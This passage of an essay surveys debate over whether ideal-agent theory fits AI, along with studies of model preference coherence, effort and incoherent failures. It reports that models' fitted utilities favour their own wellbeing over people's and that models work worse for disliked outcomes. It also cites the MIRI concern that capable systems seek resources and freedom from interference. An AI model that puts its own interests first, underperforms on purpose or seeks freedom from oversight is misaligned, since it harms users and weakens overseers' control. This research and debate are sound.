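Rohin Shah, who also worked on alignment, doubted that such a theory would be precise enough to help. An imprecise theory can support conclusions that are only a step or two away. For example, natural selection explains why overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria. Engineers build on many more layers. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath, because every layer in between behaves almost exactly as specified. If each of 20 layers is right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 20 are right together 98% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, that falls to 12%. Shah thought it would take many layers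 to get from MIRI's work to real machine learning systems.

Demski answered that an argument for safety can rest on a few assumptions that are each very likely, as arguments in computer security try to do, so it doesn't need an accurate model of everything. This helps, but Shah pointed out that the assumptions have to be true of the system people actually build.

Ngo later explained his doubt by comparing rationality to biological fitness. He argued that "fitter" is a useful word, but "perfectly fit" probably makes no sense. An animal that lived forever and had infinitely many offspring would teach biologists very little about real animals. "Perfectly rational" might be just as meaningless, even if "more intelligent" is a meaningful term. Demski replied that agent foundations was mostly an attempt to get away from perfect rationality. He cited logical induction, a MIRI theory of how a reasoner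 with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, but admitted that it still needs a massive amount of computation.

### Theory without experiments

The argument resumed in *Agent foundations*, where Altair (2025) tried to explain why he ran no experiments. He wants to understand agents more powerful than any that exist, and he expects them to be too dangerous to build just to find out what they do. Chemists needed a great deal of data because everyday experience is compatible with many theories of matter, but Altair thinks we already have enough experience of agents and only need to understand it.

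Altair's model is the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and he proved that no such machine can answer certain questions. The same limits apply to every computer built since. Altair thinks Archimedes could not have found this theory, because nothing in his life would have suggested the right concepts. But he thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have worked it out without knowing about transistors.

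A long reply on the same page objected that the example was badly chosen. Most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and we hear about the exceptions because they make interesting stories. Computation may also be unusually easy to formalise, since philosophers have worked on consciousness for much longer without achieving anything comparable. The critic added that Altair could test his ideas on people or on today's AI models, which are easy to experiment on. If his theory applies to neither, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first powerful AI systems.

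Another commenter answered with more examples. Albert Einstein reached relativity partly by imagining how two observers would judge whether events were simultaneous. Leo Szilard used a thought experiment to work out why a tiny demon couldn't get free energy by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. The commenter accepted that most theories lead nowhere, but said that most experiments do too, and that work with a low success rate can be worthwhile if the successes are valuable enough.

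The critic replied, in the best point of the exchange, that an experiment that rules out a bad idea has done its job, and that Einstein's ideas lasted because people tested them. Progress therefore depends on how quickly researchers find out that they are wrong. Suppose one idea in 100 is right, however people come up with it. Someone who can reject a bad idea in a month needs a little over eight years, on average, to find a good one, while someone who takes three years per idea needs 300. Theorists have faster ways to reject ideas, such as finding a contradiction or a known fact that doesn't fit, but a consistent theory of the wrong thing can survive both.

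Altair replied that he constantly checks whether his assumptions match reality, and that he intends to apply the theory once he has one. After more than three years he still didn't have one, and he said he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years. Another commenter had already used this kind of theory to make a testable prediction. AIXI's predictor gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce, and the commenter had predicted that language models would do reasonably well on such sequences without special training. An experiment apparently confirmed this, though the commenter called the connection very loose.

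Ngo wrote in the same discussion that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held something close to the realism he had criticised in 2018. He even thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Yudkowsky and the bitter lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had criticised Cyc and similar projects for years, though he may look like an obvious target for the argument from history. One critic, who had worked around machine learning since the 1990s, said that MIRI's papers had a "Cyc smell" because they seemed to treat alignment as a mathematical problem with a mathematical solution. When a reader pointed out Yudkowsky's earlier criticism of Cyc, the critic accepted the correction. Hoping for an elegant theory of intelligence may be a mistake, but it is not the same as typing in millions of facts.

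MIRI's leaders don't expect advanced AI to be simple inside either. In a passage quoted in the long reply to Altair, Nate Soares, who has led MIRI, predicted that the first minds people make will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate part that holds the goal. Soares and Yudkowsky consider this a reason to worry. Their main fear requires only a simple description of behaviour, that a sufficiently capable system will pursue its goals effectively, whatever is inside it. Such a system would tend to seek resources and freedom from interference, since both help with almost any goal.

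Yudkowsky has also used the bitter lesson himself, to argue against arranging several AI agents into a team. He argued that in the limit there is "zero alpha for multiple agents over one agent", meaning no advantage to the team. In his view, training could build anything useful about the arrangement into a single agent more effectively than a person could design it. He granted that a team with more compute can beat a more efficient single agent with less.

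The harness experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues fit this, since their single agent won more medals than their teams did. But one reply to Yudkowsky was that many things are true in the limit and false in practice. Another was that a team might be easier to keep safe, which would be a reason to impose one even if it performed somewhat worse.

Yudkowsky's version of the bitter lesson and his claim that capable systems will pursue goals effectively are both about what such systems end up like, however they are developed. Someone can therefore accept everything Sutton wrote about hand-built knowledge and still think that ideal-agent theory describes where AI is heading.

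### Where the argument from history applies

History is strong evidence against using an ideal-agent theory as a design, because neither approximations of AIXI nor systems with neatly organised contents have matched learned systems across a broad range of tasks. This counts against MIRI's old hope of designing a capable AI from principles that people understand, but it doesn't show that MIRI was wrong to want such an AI. An engineer may reasonably prefer a bridge whose strength she can calculate to a stronger one that nobody can analyse, even if the first turns out to be very hard to build.

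The same history is weak evidence about the limit that systems approach as they become more capable. Cyc's failure is evidence about one way of building a system, whereas a claim about the limit is supposed to hold however a system was built. The success of deep learning doesn't support the claim either, because learned systems could end up behaving like expected utility maximisers, like people, or like neither. Ngo's suspicion that "perfectly rational" is an empty phrase is a more serious objection, since it would still apply if Cyc had succeeded.

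The success of learned systems hardly counts against a theory that people use to clarify concepts, because the theory doesn't compete with those systems. The record of mathematical theories is more relevant, and the critic's point about selected examples applies there. Such a theory fails if it carefully defines something that no real system resembles, and researchers will discover this only by comparing it with real systems. That comparison has become much easier because today's AI models will answer thousands of questions about what they prefer. Researchers can check whether the models' choices become more like those of an ideal agent as the models improve.

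### Do models' choices become more coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, because a model may pick whichever comes first more often.

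They then looked for utilities that would account for the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some randomness. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, while a bicycle has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The difference between the averages is 0.8 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 79% of the time.

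Larger models looked more like the agents in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem:

- **Transitivity.** Random choices would produce circular preferences, like those of the agent that kept paying to swap fruit, in 25% of groups of three. In the largest models the figure was below 1%.
- **Fit.** The utilities became better at predicting choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting.
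- **Gambles.** The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results.
- **Open questions.** The researchers also asked questions without fixed options, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models.

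If this result holds up, it is the sort of evidence that would support the limit claim, because nobody wrote the axioms into the models. But philosophers have long pointed out that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses a harder test. If a model would rather have a charity save 10 lives than have a new museum open, it should also prefer saving 20 lives to the museum.

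They took outcomes from the earlier study and used an AI model to write weaker and stronger versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven steps. After checking the ladders, they kept 100. They compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and counted how often the model chose the ladder's version. A ladder passed against a given outcome if this figure never fell from one step to the next. These are the pass rates for three sizes of the same model:

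| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply grow with capability.

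The two studies conflict less than this suggests. A model fails a ladder if it has a single small dip. If it gets each of the six steps in the right order 94% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass only 69% of the time. At 80% per step, it will pass 26% of the time. A utility function can therefore predict most choices well while the model fails many ladders. But the ladder test is lenient in one way, because a model that never chooses the ladder's version passes with a flat line of zeros. The comparison of sizes covers only three recent models, while Mazeika's group compared 23 that differed much more in ability. Coherence could rise with ability over a wide range and still vary unpredictably among strong models.

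Another doubt is whether the preferences belong to the model or to the situation. Mazeika's group found that its results held when it reworded the questions or translated them into seven languages. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deploying a model in a different context, which is a bigger change than rewording a question, can reshape its preferences. If a model ranks outcomes differently as a tutor and as a sales assistant, it may need a different utility function for each job.

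### Do models act on their preferences?

An agent that maximises utility has to act on its preferences as well as state them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models do this. They first repeated the choice experiment and again found consistent preferences, with utilities that predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges compared work written for a high-ranked outcome with work written for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which.

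| What the researchers changed | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, compared with a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", compared with "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference.

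The models weren't doing their best, which weakens one possible defence of the idea that they maximise utility. An ideal agent would do its best for a small prize as well as a large one, as long as effort had no downside and either prize was better than none. But in the encouragement test, both versions of the prompt offered money for a children's hospital, and the models still wrote better when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well. They may not have believed the prizes were real, though harmful ones did make their work worse. The simplest explanation is that the fitted utilities describe how a model answers questions about outcomes but, at least in these tasks, have very little to do with how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman point out that earlier researchers did find that preferences predicted some other behaviour, such as advice about donations.

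### Do models' mistakes become less coherent?

Another line of research starts from failures. If an AI does something nobody wanted, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be doing something different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right answer, and variance is how much results differ from their average. Hägele's group used the share of the error that comes from variance as its measure of incoherence. Here are four invented systems that each try twice to hit 100:

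| System | Results | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 101, 103 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| D | 99, 101 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The researchers tested several models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. For most tasks they collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

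The effect of size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as learning the right goal faster than learning to pursue it steadily. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

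RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that this isn't what most people mean by incoherence. By this measure, System D in the table has the worst possible score even though it lands much closer to the target than A, while a rock is perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. He also pointed out that the smaller networks had a large bias because they lacked the ability to follow the path, not because they had a different goal, and that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. Another commenter noted that randomness is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock, paper, scissors, where a perfect player is deliberately unpredictable.

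One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion and that the group had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the general approach. He trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may explain the result about longer reasoning, a possibility the experiment can't rule out. If a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for any of them, longer reasoning will lead to more varied answers, whichever model does it.

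Some people expect AI to become good at achieving goals in general before it reliably has the right goal. One defender of the paper argued that such a system should fail consistently, because it can achieve the goal it has. If the measured failures are mostly inconsistent, that is still some evidence against this expectation, at least for the models tested.

### Stable preferences and unsteady work

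The study of choices and the study of errors measure different things, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. A beginner at chess wants to win every game but loses each one in a different way. A language model could likewise rank outcomes consistently but behave erratically when it works on a task for hours.

The methods also treat randomness differently. If a model picks the parrot 79% of the time, the result under Mazeika's method is a moderate difference between two utilities. The same variation would be counted as incoherence under Hägele's method if the parrot were the correct answer to a test question. The models in Mazeika's main experiment had to produce only a single letter, while the variance in Hägele's study was greatest when models reasoned or acted for longest. Expected utility theory may therefore describe a model's short answers fairly well but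 its long projects poorly.

That could change, because AI companies want agents that work reliably for long periods. Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging several attempts at the same question reduces variance. Averaging four cuts it to about a quarter and doesn't change the bias. An agent usually can't do this in the real world, where it can't take back an email or a payment, but it can learn to notice and correct its mistakes. The researchers also warn about tasks where people have trained a model towards the wrong objective. As models improve, both the variance and the failures to follow the training objective may shrink. The remaining errors would then come mostly from the objective itself, and the model would make them consistently.
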